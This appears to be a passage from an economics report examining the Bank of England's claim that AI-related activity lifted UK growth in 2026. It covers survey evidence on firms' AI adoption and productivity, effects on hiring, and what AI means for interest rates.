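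**Energy support.** The government removed VAT, a sales tax, from household electricity bills in October 2026, too late to affect growth in the second or third quarter. The Bank expects the measures in the October Budget to raise demand by only 0.1% in the financial year 2026–27.

The energy shock may have done less damage than the Bank feared. Many firms had fixed-price contracts or had hedged against higher prices, so they had not yet paid the full cost. But the Bank expects higher energy prices to lower GDP by about 0.25% by mid-2027. Even if none of that reduction had happened yet, it would explain less than a third of the 0.8-point miss.

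**Stockbuilding.** Firms sometimes build up stocks of goods when they fear shortages, which can temporarily make growth look stronger. They may have done this early in the year. Before statistical adjustments, stocks rose by £4.0bn in the first quarter, then fell by £3.4bn in the second and £2.0bn in the third. The switch from building stocks to running them down would have cut second-quarter growth by about a percentage point, and the slower fall in the third quarter would have added back only 0.2 points. Stocks therefore reduced growth over the two quarters in which GDP beat the forecast.

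**Demand from abroad** is a stronger explanation. The UK's trading partners grew faster than the Bank had expected, by 0.4 percentage points in the year to the second quarter and 0.3 points in the year to the third. The Bank raised its forecast for UK export growth in 2026 from 2.4% to 3.6%, which adds about 0.35 points to GDP growth before subtracting the imported parts used in those exports. In the third quarter, export volumes were 5.0% higher than a year earlier.

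AI is part of this explanation too. The Bank thinks that AI investment in the US and exports of AI equipment from Asia supported the world economy, along with higher public spending in the euro area. According to *转型中的央行* ("Central banks in transition"), a Chinese news report (亓, 2026), Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, said at the Bund Summit, a finance conference, in October that the global AI supply chain had helped European trade do better than expected. He also thought that AI was boosting Europe's economy less than America's. American data centres might therefore have increased a British exporter's sales even if nobody in the UK had invested in AI.

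The Bank raised interest rates sharply between 2021 and 2023, which held back spending for some time afterwards. It now suspects that this effect may have faded sooner than expected. This is plausible, but the Bank gives no figure for it, and nobody can observe it directly.

**Errors in the data** could explain why GDP growth beat the forecast by 0.2 percentage points in the second quarter, because the ONS's first estimate of quarterly growth typically differs by 0.27 points from the figure it publishes three years later. They are less likely to explain the third-quarter gap of 0.6 points, which is more than twice the usual revision. On average, the ONS also revises growth up slightly, which would widen the gap.

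The third-quarter surprise, however, depends heavily on the output figures, which include the 4.4% rise in computer programming. Business surveys pointed to growth of only about 0.2% in that quarter, close to the July forecast. The ONS also adjusts its spending figures to match its estimate of output. The change in that adjustment between the second and third quarters was worth about 0.4% of GDP, so the spending data alone would have shown noticeably weaker growth.

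The Bank has some good reasons to think the strength was real. UK growth has recently tended to be fast in the first half of the year and slow in the second, but in 2026 the fast growth continued into the summer. Private-sector surveys also improved, though they remained weaker than GDP. Later revisions could shrink the surprise, but they would have to be unusually large to remove it.

### Frenkel's objection

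Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, raised a more general problem with explanations like Bailey's at the same conference in October. He was discussing the world economy and did not mention the UK. He said economists had seen signs of fragility everywhere for two years, yet the world had done better than they feared, and AI had become the all-purpose explanation for failed forecasts. 亓 reported that he advised against relying too much on this explanation before anyone understood how AI had produced the result.

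The objection has some force in the UK. An economist can almost always find AI spending in an economy that is doing well, but it is harder to find people who predicted that this spending would rescue growth. The Bank did not predict this in July, when it expected business investment to fall.

The figures for 2025 also show how easy it is to choose AI as an explanation after the fact. Business investment rose by 4.3% that year, according to the MTA, and technology equipment and intellectual property contributed most to its growth in the third quarter. Yet GDP grew by only 0.0%, 0.2% and 0.0% in the last three quarters of the year. AI investment would have been an obvious explanation for strong growth in those quarters, but few people asked why it had not helped more when growth was weak.

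Still, the UK explanation is more specific than the kind Frenkel criticised. The ONS identified one industry that grew unusually fast and AI-related businesses within it that reported large increases in sales. The Bank's regional staff also heard from firms that AI spending was behind some of the recent investment. These sources are at least partly independent, and they fit reports from business groups. Morrison warned of a "two-speed economy" in which a few larger firms and sectors were investing while most smaller firms had stopped. An economist at the Confederation of British Industry, another business group, said activity was more subdued outside information, communications and professional services. A general recovery in demand would probably have been spread more evenly across firms and sectors.

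AI could also plausibly raise growth this early by increasing demand. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, told the conference that AI expansion affects demand before it affects supply, which adds to inflation. The Bank also thinks AI has so far mainly boosted demand in the UK. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Group Weighs Energy Shock and Financial Risks* (2026), investors who met MPC members on 18 November also discussed whether AI-related activity could add to inflation.

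The evidence therefore partly meets Frenkel's demand for understanding. It is fairly clear how AI work could have raised UK output in 2026, and in which industry. The amount is much less certain, because it depends on a single proxy and on the trend Bank staff chose. The evidence is also better for AI-related services than for AI investment in the strict sense. The two overlap when a programmer sells software a client will use for years, but the official figures do not show how often that happened. If most of the new work was advice and short subscriptions, Bailey was right that AI was helping business services, but much of that work was not investment.

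## How widely do UK firms use AI, and what has it done for productivity and jobs?

Between a third and seven in ten UK firms with at least ten staff use AI, depending on the survey, but few use it heavily. Firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years and barely changed how many people they employ.

### How many firms use AI

In the ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees said in June 2026 that they used at least one AI technology, up from about 12% in September 2023.

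The Decision Maker Panel, a survey the Bank of England runs with academic partners, gives a much higher figure. It covers chief financial officers at small, medium and large businesses, according to the Bank's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined the panel's answers with those from similar surveys in the US, Germany and Australia, covering nearly 6,000 senior executives in all. About 71% of the UK firms used at least one AI technology, compared with 78% in the US and 69% across the four countries. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

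Estimates from other surveys also vary. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reported on a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 54% of firms were using AI, up from 35% in 2025 and 25% in 2024. About 94% of respondents were small or medium-sized firms. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reported that a much smaller share of micro and small firms used AI regularly, and that an even smaller share had made it part of daily work across the business.

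| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS business survey | Businesses with 10 or more staff | June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Decision Maker Panel | Finance chiefs at firms with 10 or more staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | At least one AI technology | 71% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | Mostly small and medium-sized firms | Published March 2026 | Actively using AI | 54% |
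| Small-business survey | 1,320 micro and small firms | 2026 | Regular use | 21% |
| Small-business survey | The same firms | 2026 | Part of daily work across the business | 6% |

### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the gap between 35% and 71% comes from weighting. The ONS figure is a share of businesses, so a workshop with 12 staff counts as much as a supermarket chain. The Decision Maker Panel normally weights its answers by employment, so the chain counts for far more. Suppose 27 of 90 small firms with 10 staff each use AI, and so do five of ten large firms with 1,000 staff each. Only 32% of the firms use AI, but they employ 48% of the workers.

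Weighting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even among businesses with 250 or more employees, only 49% told the ONS that they used AI. For weighting alone to produce the 71% figure, AI use would have to be far more common in the very largest companies than in other large ones. The gap is more puzzling because the executives answered at least five months before the ONS's June survey, and adoption was rising over that period.

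The samples also differ, because the ONS survey leaves out finance and insurance, according to an ONS (2026) reply to a freedom of information request. Banks and insurers probably use AI heavily, but they employ only about 3% of UK workers, so including them would raise the ONS estimate of AI use by a couple of percentage points at most.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. The ONS suggests that lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or by particular parts of a business, while higher ones reflect senior managers' broader view of whether the firm uses any AI at all. For example, a finance director who knows that the marketing team drafts adverts with a chatbot may answer yes, while a colleague filling in a form about the company's operations may not think of it.

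Employers also don't know about all of their staff's AI use. In May and June 2026, 55% of workers told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first includes self-employed people and anyone using AI for a course. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by the ONS, put the share of UK workers using AI at around 36%, against 43% in the US. For a 2025 survey by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses and asked for the person responsible for technology. *AI Adoption Research*, the resulting study, acknowledges that this would also miss AI use that staff kept to themselves.

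The 71% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of people who work for a firm where somebody uses AI. The 35% figure is closer to the share of businesses that regard AI as part of how they operate. Neither is a good guide to AI's effect on productivity, which depends on how much work people do with it.

### Few firms use it heavily

In the 2026 survey the ONS asked firms for the first time how extensively they used AI. Among businesses with ten or more staff that used AI, 10% said they used it extensively, which is 3.5% of all businesses of that size. In response to a separate question, 15% said that more than half of their employees used AI in their daily work.

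Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, but small firms that use it are more likely to use it extensively.

| Number of employees | Use AI | Of those, use it extensively | Extensive users as a share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 28% | 17% | About 5% |
| 250 or more | 49% | 9% | About 4% |

On this measure the advantage of large firms disappears. That may be partly because a firm of four people can use AI throughout the business more easily than a firm of 4,000. Large firms were also much more likely to say they did not know how extensively they used AI.

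Firms have not added many kinds of AI either. The average firm using AI used 1.4 types in September 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were the most common, used by 18% of businesses with ten or more staff, followed by tools for creating images and other visual content (16%) and machine learning for processing data (12%). The number of types is a crude measure of how heavily a firm uses AI, because a law firm that runs every contract through one language model counts the same as a plumber who once used a chatbot to write a leaflet.

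Executives' own use of AI looks similar. More than two-thirds of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it regularly, but they averaged 1.5 hours a week.

AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. In information and communication, which includes programmers, software firms and data processors, 58% of businesses used AI, compared with 13% in construction. The ONS found that AI use was both more common and more intensive in industries that depend on digital technology or specialist knowledge, which fits Bailey's emphasis on business services.

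Among business services firms, those in information and communication and in professional, scientific and technical activities (which include law and consulting) tend to buy AI software or ready-made AI services. Those in administrative and support services, such as employment agencies, most commonly use free AI tools, which add nothing to recorded AI investment.

Around 60% of firms that use AI use it to improve their operations, while far fewer use it to develop new products or enter new markets. When the ONS asked what had delayed adoption, 41% of businesses reported no obstacle. Lack of expertise was one of the most common obstacles, cited by about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff. Between 7% and 14% of firms in each size group cited cost. These answers suggest that many firms could easily use more AI but have not yet found enough uses for it.

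### The Bank's estimate of the productivity gain

Firms in the Decision Maker Panel estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years, according to the Bank of England's November Monetary Policy Report. The Bank calculated from this that AI had added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024.

The conversion is simple division:

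0.5% ÷ 3 years ≈ 0.17% a year

Compounding makes no practical difference to a number this small. The Bank's range allows for rounding and uncertainty about when the gains occurred. If firms had made the whole gain in the two and a half years since early 2024, the annual rate would be 0.2%.

The survey teams asked executives what effect AI had had on their own firms over the previous three years and what effect they expected over the next three. The Bank reports the average answer but not how many firms answered or how widely their replies varied, so it is hard to judge how precise the 0.5% is.

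In a 36-hour week, 0.5% is about 11 minutes per employee. A firm would reach that average if a fifth of its staff each saved a little under an hour a week and used the time to produce more. Measured productivity would not change if they took longer breaks instead.

The average also covers large differences between firms. In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment. If the same was true of the UK firms behind the Bank's figure, the remaining tenth would need to have gained about 5% on average to produce the overall 0.5%. The national estimate would then depend on a small group of respondents, and a few overenthusiastic answers could change it noticeably.

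The Bank says the UK estimate is similar to those from other countries. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because researchers coordinated the surveys and asked similar executives similar questions. Any shared tendency to exaggerate or overlook AI's effects would appear in all the surveys.

### How far to trust executives' answers

Executives know things about their firms that official statisticians do not. A finance director may know that new software has cut the time the accounts team takes to close the books from five days to three. National statistics record only the firm's output and staff, not why they changed.

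But to answer the question, executives also have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, and few firms run experiments to measure the difference. If a sales team brought in 4% more business after it started using AI, its manager has to guess how much of the increase came from AI and how much from a better market, a new colleague or a rival's mistakes.

Such guesses could be too low, because an executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week may not notice that junior staff use it all day, and may round a real gain of 0.3% down to nothing. They could also be too high, because someone who approved an expensive AI contract has a reason to believe it worked, and many people count the time AI saves drafting a document but forget the time spent checking it.

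An accurate answer about one firm can still mislead about the economy as a whole. Suppose an advertising agency uses AI to write better pitches and wins £1m of work from a competitor. If the agency handles the extra work without hiring anyone, its productivity rises. If the competitor keeps its staff, its productivity falls. The agency would probably credit AI for its gain, but the competitor might put its loss down to a bad year.

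The 0.5% figure is best treated as a rough indication that the effect so far is small. Executives would almost certainly have noticed a gain of 10%, so the figure is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed British firms. It is too imprecise to distinguish reliably between a gain of 0.2% and one of 1%.

### Why AI users may already have been more productive

Researchers could avoid relying on executives' opinions by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not, but the two groups probably differed to begin with. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms used AI more. Earlier ONS research found that firms with better management practices were more likely to adopt advanced technologies, including AI.

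An invented example shows how misleading the simplest comparison can be:

| | Output per hour before | Output per hour after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopts AI | £60.00 | £61.00 | 1.7% |
| Firm that does not | £50.00 | £50.50 | 1.0% |

The AI user already produced 20% more per hour than the other firm before adopting AI, and 21% more afterwards, so AI did not cause most of the gap. Comparing the two firms' productivity growth gives a better estimate and suggests an effect of about 0.7%. Even that may be too high, because a well-managed firm might have grown faster without AI. For example, it may have replaced a bad supplier and reorganised its warehouse when it bought AI.

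The bias can also run the other way. A struggling firm may adopt AI to cut costs, and its productivity may keep falling for unrelated reasons. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare similar firms that differ in their use of AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, as in a randomised trial. The UK surveys do not provide this comparison. They rely on executives' estimates of what AI changed, which avoids comparing strong firms with weak ones but again depends on guesswork.

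### What official productivity figures show

Recent UK productivity growth is much larger than the survey estimate of AI's contribution. According to the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026), output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and output per worker was 2.0% higher. If AI added 0.17 percentage points, it accounted for about a fifteenth of the rise in output per hour.

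*Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) splits the 2.5% annual rise in output per hour into a 2.0% rise in output and a 0.5% fall in hours worked. More than half of the year's increase came in the latest quarter, when output per hour rose by 1.3%. Since GDP rose by 0.7%, hours must have fallen by around 0.6%, which is a large drop for three months. Annual growth in output per hour has also been erratic, falling from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6% in the fourth. AI use did not rise and fall in that way, so other factors, including measurement error, must explain most of the movement.

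The ONS changed its method at the same time. For years it had used a household survey to measure hours worked, and that survey increasingly overstated them. One reason, according to the Bank of England, is that people on holiday are less likely to respond, so statisticians had to estimate their hours from earlier answers. The new method combines several surveys with administrative records. Taylor (2026) reported in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that the new method raised estimated average growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. AI does not explain this upward revision, because firms did not yet have chatbots in those years.

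The Bank wrote its November analysis before the new quarterly figures appeared. Using other measures, it estimated that output per worker and per job had been growing by about 1.5% a year. It considered two explanations besides AI and thought temporary factors accounted for much of the strength.

In 2022 and 2023, when recruitment was difficult, many firms kept more staff than they needed. For example, a hotel that employs 20 people to do the work of 18 can serve more guests without hiring anyone, so output per worker rises even without new tools. The hotel can do this only until its staff are fully busy. Some businesses have told the Bank that they cannot reduce their headcount any further.

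Higher labour costs may have raised average output per hour in a different way. The government increased the minimum wage and employers' National Insurance contributions, a tax on payrolls, which made low-paid staff more expensive to employ. If nine workers each produce £60 an hour and a tenth produces £20, the average is £56. If the tenth loses their job, the average rises to £60, although the other nine produce no more than before and total output has fallen.

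Industry figures fit these explanations better than a large AI effect. Productivity growth picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, which have relatively little exposure to AI. It also picked up in information and communication, but did not exceed its pre-pandemic average. If AI were the main cause, productivity would probably have grown noticeably faster in the most exposed industries than in the rest, but the Bank found no more variation between industries than was normal before Covid.

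This is not conclusive. Technology firms may be more productive than they look, for the reasons behind the J-curve, and the industry figures still use the old method. The ONS plans to publish revised figures early in 2027. If they show a clear acceleration in programming, law and consultancy but not in catering, a larger AI effect would be more believable.

### Jobs and hiring

Firms in the Decision Maker Panel report that AI has had almost no effect on overall employment so far. The Bank of England says several 2026 studies also found no clear effect on total employment.

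The ONS found much the same. About half of businesses said AI had made no difference to their headcount, and many of the rest were unsure or said the question did not apply. Among firms that used AI to improve their operations, 6% had reduced headcount, 1% had increased it and 63% reported no change. These are shares of firms, so they do not show how many jobs were involved. IT Brief UK reports that in the British Chambers of Commerce survey, 95% of the small and medium-sized firms that used AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% said job roles were unchanged.

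AI can change what people do without changing how many people a firm employs. For example, a designer might edit generated images instead of drawing from scratch. More than half of the businesses that used AI to create visual content told the ONS it had affected creative or design roles. Among businesses using machine learning to process data, 41% reported effects on administrative or clerical roles.

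Hiring may be a more sensitive measure. The Bank's regional staff, called Agents, regularly talk to businesses. In November the Bank said that, according to these businesses, AI was making firms less likely to hire people or replace those who left, but not much more likely to dismiss anyone.

A firm can shrink this way without making anyone redundant. If 150 people leave a company of 1,000 each year and it replaces only 140 of them, its workforce falls by 1% a year. The people who would have got the other ten jobs don't appear in a count of layoffs. Many of them may be young, since people looking for a first job depend on vacancies.

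The Agents' evidence comes from conversations rather than a statistical sample, and firms have had other reasons to hire less. The Bank of England's December *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025) reported that more firms were not replacing leavers and were looking for efficiency gains. The same firms faced squeezed profit margins and a weak economy. In February 2026 the Agents heard that more firms than expected had cut staff because of the minimum wage and payroll tax. A manager may leave a post empty to save money and then use AI to cover some of the work. AI would then have made the decision easier without causing it.

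The Bank's deputy governor Clare Lombardelli described a similar pattern the day after Bailey's lecture. *BoE deputy signals more hikes in 'low-hire, low-fire' dynamic* (Popowicz, 2026) reported her view that young people were having difficulties that the headline employment figures didn't show. AI would produce this pattern if it were discouraging recruitment, but so would higher labour costs and general caution.

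### What firms expect next

According to the Bank of England, firms in the Decision Maker Panel expect AI to add about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, more than five times the rate they report so far. They expect roughly half of this to come from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth.

Labour productivity growth is approximately output growth minus employment growth, so 0.45 points more output growth and 0.45 points less employment growth give the 0.9 points. If employment growth were 0.45 points a year lower across all of the roughly 34 million people in work in the UK, there would be about 150,000 fewer jobs than otherwise after one year and about 450,000 fewer after three. Employment could still rise, but more slowly. The true figure would probably be smaller, because the panel does not cover the public sector or the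 smallest firms.

Yotzov and colleagues reported that, on average across four countries, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over three years, with output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower. The expected productivity gain is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, about half the Bank's UK figure. British executives may be more optimistic than the others, or the Bank may have used more recent answers. Higher output and lower employment contribute to that gain in nearly the same proportions in both sets of figures.

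About 60% of executives expected AI to have no effect on the number of jobs at their firms over the next three years, according to the NBER. About 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, about 5% expected a larger one, and around another 5% expected a small increase. Employees were more optimistic, expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives' views probably deserve more weight because they decide how many people to hire, though they have less reason to worry about being wrong.

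The expected 0.9 points should not count as evidence that AI is already helping the economy, because it is a forecast by executives, most of whose firms have noticed no effect yet. These executives hear constantly that AI will transform their industry, and some have budgets to justify. There are still good reasons to expect the gains to increase. AI systems are much more capable than they were three years ago, and most firms that use them have barely started.

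### How a small productivity gain fits with a larger contribution to growth

The figure of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year is an estimate of how much more efficiently firms work because they use AI. It is compatible with the Bank's estimate that new AI-related activity supplied just under a fifth of GDP growth in 2026, which would be about 0.4 points over the year, because the Bank was estimating how much more the firms that build and install AI are producing.

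Suppose a consultancy does £10m of work a year, but its staff have time to do £11m. A German bank then pays it £1m to set up an AI system. UK GDP rises by £1m and the consultancy's output per hour by 10%, although its staff work no faster than before. Its finance director, asked how much AI had improved the firm's own productivity, might say "not at all", because the firm simply had more customers.

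When a British retailer buys long-lasting software from the consultancy, the purchase also adds to GDP straight away, but the retailer's finance director may report no productivity gain while staff are still learning the system.

Total hours worked in the UK fell over the past year, so the growth in AI services did not come from the country as a whole working longer. Some programmers and consultants may have been busier, as in the example, and others may have moved from less productive industries. Either would raise official productivity without anyone using AI to work faster, which is another reason the official figures can rise by much more than firms attribute to AI.

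The periods also differ. The larger figure covers growth since the start of 2026, when AI services were expanding quickly, while firms averaged their gains over three years, starting when about one in eight of them used AI. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because a software company that sells AI systems and also uses AI to write code faster would contribute to both.

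## How does the claim fit the Bank's growth outlook?

The Bank of England's November forecast includes the help from AI spending that Bailey described in Zurich, mostly as part of strong growth in 2026. The forecast does not include the faster growth he hoped technology would bring. The Bank assumes productivity will grow by 1% a year, about the average since the financial crisis, and treats AI as a reason it might grow faster.

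### The forecast year by year

The Bank of England expects growth to slow after 2026 and inflation to stay well above its 2% target until 2028. July's forecasts, which ended in 2028, are in brackets.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.6% (1.1%) | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.2% (1.7%) | 1.5% |
| Output compared with potential supply | −1.0% (−1.1%) | −1.1% (−1.1%) | −1.3% (−0.8%) | −1.2% |
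| Unemployment rate | 4.8% (5.0%) | 4.9% (5.3%) | 5.1% (5.2%) | 5.0% |
| Inflation in the last quarter | 3.8% (3.2%) | 4.0% (2.1%) | 2.0% (1.9%) | 1.8% |

Potential supply is the output an economy can sustain without adding to inflation pressure. The second row shows the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and potential supply. In 2026 the economy produces about 1% less than its potential, so it has some spare capacity. The Bank expects spare capacity to increase slightly by 2028.

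The Bank expects GDP in the last quarter of 2026 to be about 1% higher than its July forecast implied, but it expects most of that gain to disappear by the end of 2028. It forecasts growth of 1.0% over the following year and 1.4% over the year after that, down from 1.4% and 1.7% in July. That would leave GDP only about 0.3% above the July forecast at the end of 2028. Energy prices and market interest rates have risen since July, and the Bank expects some of what helped the economy in 2026 to fade.

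Inflation was 3.5% in September. The Bank expects it to peak at an average of 4.9% in the second quarter of 2027, which newspapers reported as around 5%, and to return to 2% in the third quarter of 2028. In July, the Bank expected a peak of 3.2% around the turn of the year.

Most of that change comes from energy prices. Brent crude oil averaged $108 a barrel in the three weeks to 27 October, about 70% more than before the conflict in the Middle East, and UK gas for future delivery cost about 65% more than in July. The Bank expects the regulator's cap on household energy bills to rise from £1,723 in the last quarter of 2026 to around £2,150 in the first quarter of 2027. Firms will also pay more for energy as their fixed-price contracts run out. The Bank expects second-round effects to add about half a percentage point to inflation later.

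The forecasts assume that interest rates follow the path that financial markets imply, with Bank Rate at 4.9% by the end of 2027, but the MPC has not committed to that path. In a Bank survey, the median market participant expected Bank Rate to be 3.5% in two years' time, and the Bank thinks the market path is higher partly because investors want compensation for risk. If the MPC raises rates by less than markets imply, growth would probably be stronger than the table shows, even if AI made no further contribution.

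### Why the Bank raised interest rates

The MPC voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%. It was the first rise in three years, according to Ingham's *Bank of England raises rates to 4 per cent in first rise* (2026). The ninth member, Catherine Mann, wanted a rise to 4.25%, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Raises Rate to 4% in 8-1 Vote* (2026) reported. In July the committee had voted 6–3 to keep the rate at 3.75%, with the minority in favour of 4%.

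In November the MPC still saw little sign that expensive energy was pushing up other prices or wages. It raised rates because it expected more of that pressure and the economy looked less likely to contain it.

In July the Bank of England was counting on weak demand to limit price and pay rises. A café with empty tables will hesitate to pass on a higher gas bill, and a worker with few other job offers will hesitate to ask for a large pay rise. By November, growth had beaten the forecast and the job market had steadied, so customers were less able to resist higher prices and employers were less able to resist pay demands.

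AI-related activity was one source of that stronger growth, so the spending Bailey welcomed in Zurich was also a small part of the case for the rate rise four days earlier. Welcoming the spending is consistent with raising rates, because the Bank's task is to stop demand from exceeding supply. Extra demand makes that harder when inflation is already too high, even if it comes from a promising technology.

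Members agreed more on which way rates should move than on how far. ActionForex's *BoE Hikes to 4% as Inflation Forecast Nears 5%* (2026) reported that they differed over how much more tightening the economy might need. The day after Bailey's lecture, Clare Lombardelli signalled that more rises could follow.

### Where AI appears in the forecast

The Bank's summary of its main assumptions covers energy prices, second-round effects, interest rates and government policy, with no separate assumption for AI. The Bank gives no figure for how much AI investment it expects, or for how much AI will add to productivity by 2029.

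AI affects the Bank's growth forecast through demand. The Bank thinks the boost from AI may last longer than the boosts from stronger world growth and lower household saving, which also helped in 2026.

The Bank expects only a limited boost from business investment. It now forecasts that business investment will grow by 2.5% in 2027, up from 0.9% in July's forecast, then by 1.8% in 2028 and 2.3% in 2029. If business investment is about a tenth of GDP, the upgrade for 2027 adds less than 0.2 percentage points to growth, before subtracting imported equipment. All three forecasts are well below the average of 4.5% a year between 2010 and 2019, a period not known for strong investment. The overall forecast is therefore not for an investment boom, though the Bank could be expecting a lot of AI spending alongside weakness elsewhere.

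AI also affects the Bank's inflation forecast through import prices. Demand for memory chips and other AI products has raised export prices in China and the richer Asian economies. A British family may pay more for a laptop because data centres abroad need the same components. The Bank expects these higher export prices, together with higher energy costs abroad, to help push UK inflation in goods other than food and energy above 2.5% by mid-2027. Chinese exports used to hold UK inflation down, but the Bank now counts a further rise in their prices as a risk.

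Bailey's lecture was hopeful about productivity, but the Bank has changed its productivity outlook little. It assumes trend growth of 1% a year. On the ONS's new method, output per hour grew by close to 1% a year between 2009 and 2024, a period that includes the aftermath of the financial crisis, Brexit and the pandemic. Using the same rate for the late 2020s implies that AI will make no visible difference to the trend. AI could still supply some of the 1%, but only if everything else contributes less than it used to.

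The forecast for GDP is consistent with this. The report gives the output gap but no growth rate for potential supply, which can be worked out roughly:

Growth in potential supply ≈ GDP growth − change in the output gap

The Bank forecasts that GDP will grow by 1.3% in 2027 while the output gap moves from −1.0% to −1.1%, which implies that potential supply will grow by about 1.4%. The same calculation gives 1.4% for 2028 and 2029. The Bank expects the adult population to grow by nearly 0.7% a year, but slightly shorter hours and lower participation in work reduce labour supply growth to about 0.4%. Productivity growth of 1% brings the total to 1.4%, leaving no additional growth from AI. Rounding could conceal a contribution of about a tenth of a percentage point, but the acceleration that firms say they expect is larger than that.

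The Bank's November forecast for potential supply growth in 2027 is a little higher than the figure of about 1.1% based on July's data. But the Bank did not change its 2027 forecast for growth in output per worker, and it cut the 2028 forecast from 1.0% to 0.8%. The 2027 supply upgrade seems to come from employment, which the Bank now expects to grow by 0.7% that year instead of 0.4%.

The Bank's estimate of how much the economy can produce at the end of 2026 changed more. GDP is about 1% higher than in July's forecast, but spare capacity is only 0.3 points smaller, at 1.0% instead of 1.3%. Unless the Bank also changed its estimate of spare capacity at the start of the year, it must have raised its estimate of what the economy can produce by about 0.7%, or around £20bn a year. Without that increase, spare capacity would be about 0.3%, and the argument for higher interest rates would be much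 stronger.

The Bank thinks spare capacity has held steady because firms do not report working much closer to their limits than a year ago and unemployment has levelled off. Firms' survey answers suggest that AI adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity, so it may account for a little of the extra supply, but most of the 0.7% would still come from other causes.

The Bank treats AI's larger potential gains only as a risk that its forecast will prove too low. It says this risk is growing, because adoption may speed up and raise productivity growth both within the forecast period and beyond it. It cites Bailey's own work on how uncertain the size and timing of the gains are. But it has not published a scenario with faster productivity growth. Its two alternative scenarios cover higher energy prices and weaker demand, and both have lower growth in 2027 than the main forecast. The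 fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes, don't lean upwards to allow for AI either. The Bank bases their width on past forecast errors and no longer uses their shape to show which way the risks point.

### Does AI push interest rates up or down?

That depends on whether AI adds more to spending or to what the economy can produce. Under a simple rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, a central bank sets its interest rate half a percentage point higher when output rises by 1% relative to potential supply, if inflation is unchanged. The Bank of England uses a rule of this type as one guide among several.

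Take an economy with 1% spare capacity, as the UK has now:

| What AI does | Output | Potential supply | Spare capacity | Effect on interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises spending only | +0.4% | No change | 0.6% | +0.2 points |
| Raises productivity only | No change | +0.4% | 1.4% | −0.2 points |
| Raises both equally | +0.4% | +0.4% | 1.0% | None |

The first row uses the UK's own figure for new AI-related activity in 2026, about 0.4% of GDP. Productivity gains of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points would offset part of that, so demand would exceed supply by 0.2 to 0.3 points. On Taylor's rule, this would justify an interest rate 0.10 to 0.15 points higher, about half of November's rise. The estimate is crude because the Bank's measure has weaknesses, but it suggests AI has put only mild upward pressure on UK interest rates so far.

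Donald Kohn's argument that AI raises demand before supply applies more strongly to the US. In October he told reporters that demand would stay ahead of supply in the near to medium term, according to the Chinese news report *前美联储副主席：AI技术与劳动力市场互动如何影响美联储政策* (后, 2026). AI infrastructure requires particular kinds of equipment and workers. In an economy already at full employment, companies have to compete for them, which pushes up prices and wages. Kohn said this was one reason the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had started raising rates in September.

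Serving Fed officials have made similar arguments. Governor Lisa Cook named AI's effect on inflation as a leading risk for 2027 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*). She expects productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within the next few years, but worries about when those gains will arrive and where the next shortages will be (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). In November the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also said that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*).

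Before he became chair of the Fed, Kevin Warsh made the best-known case for the opposite policy, lower interest rates. He expected AI to raise productivity so much that the economy could grow quickly without inflation. He took as his model Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed during the computer boom of the 1990s. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes how Greenspan resisted calls for higher rates in the mid-1990s because he noticed, long before most economists, that firms were becoming more productive.

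Official statistics can take years to record an improvement in productivity, as the ONS's recent revisions showed. A central bank that waits for proof of higher productivity may keep rates too high and discourage the investment that would have eased inflationary pressure. If a logistics company cancels new software because borrowing costs too much, the country loses the company's spending now and the extra deliveries it could have handled later.

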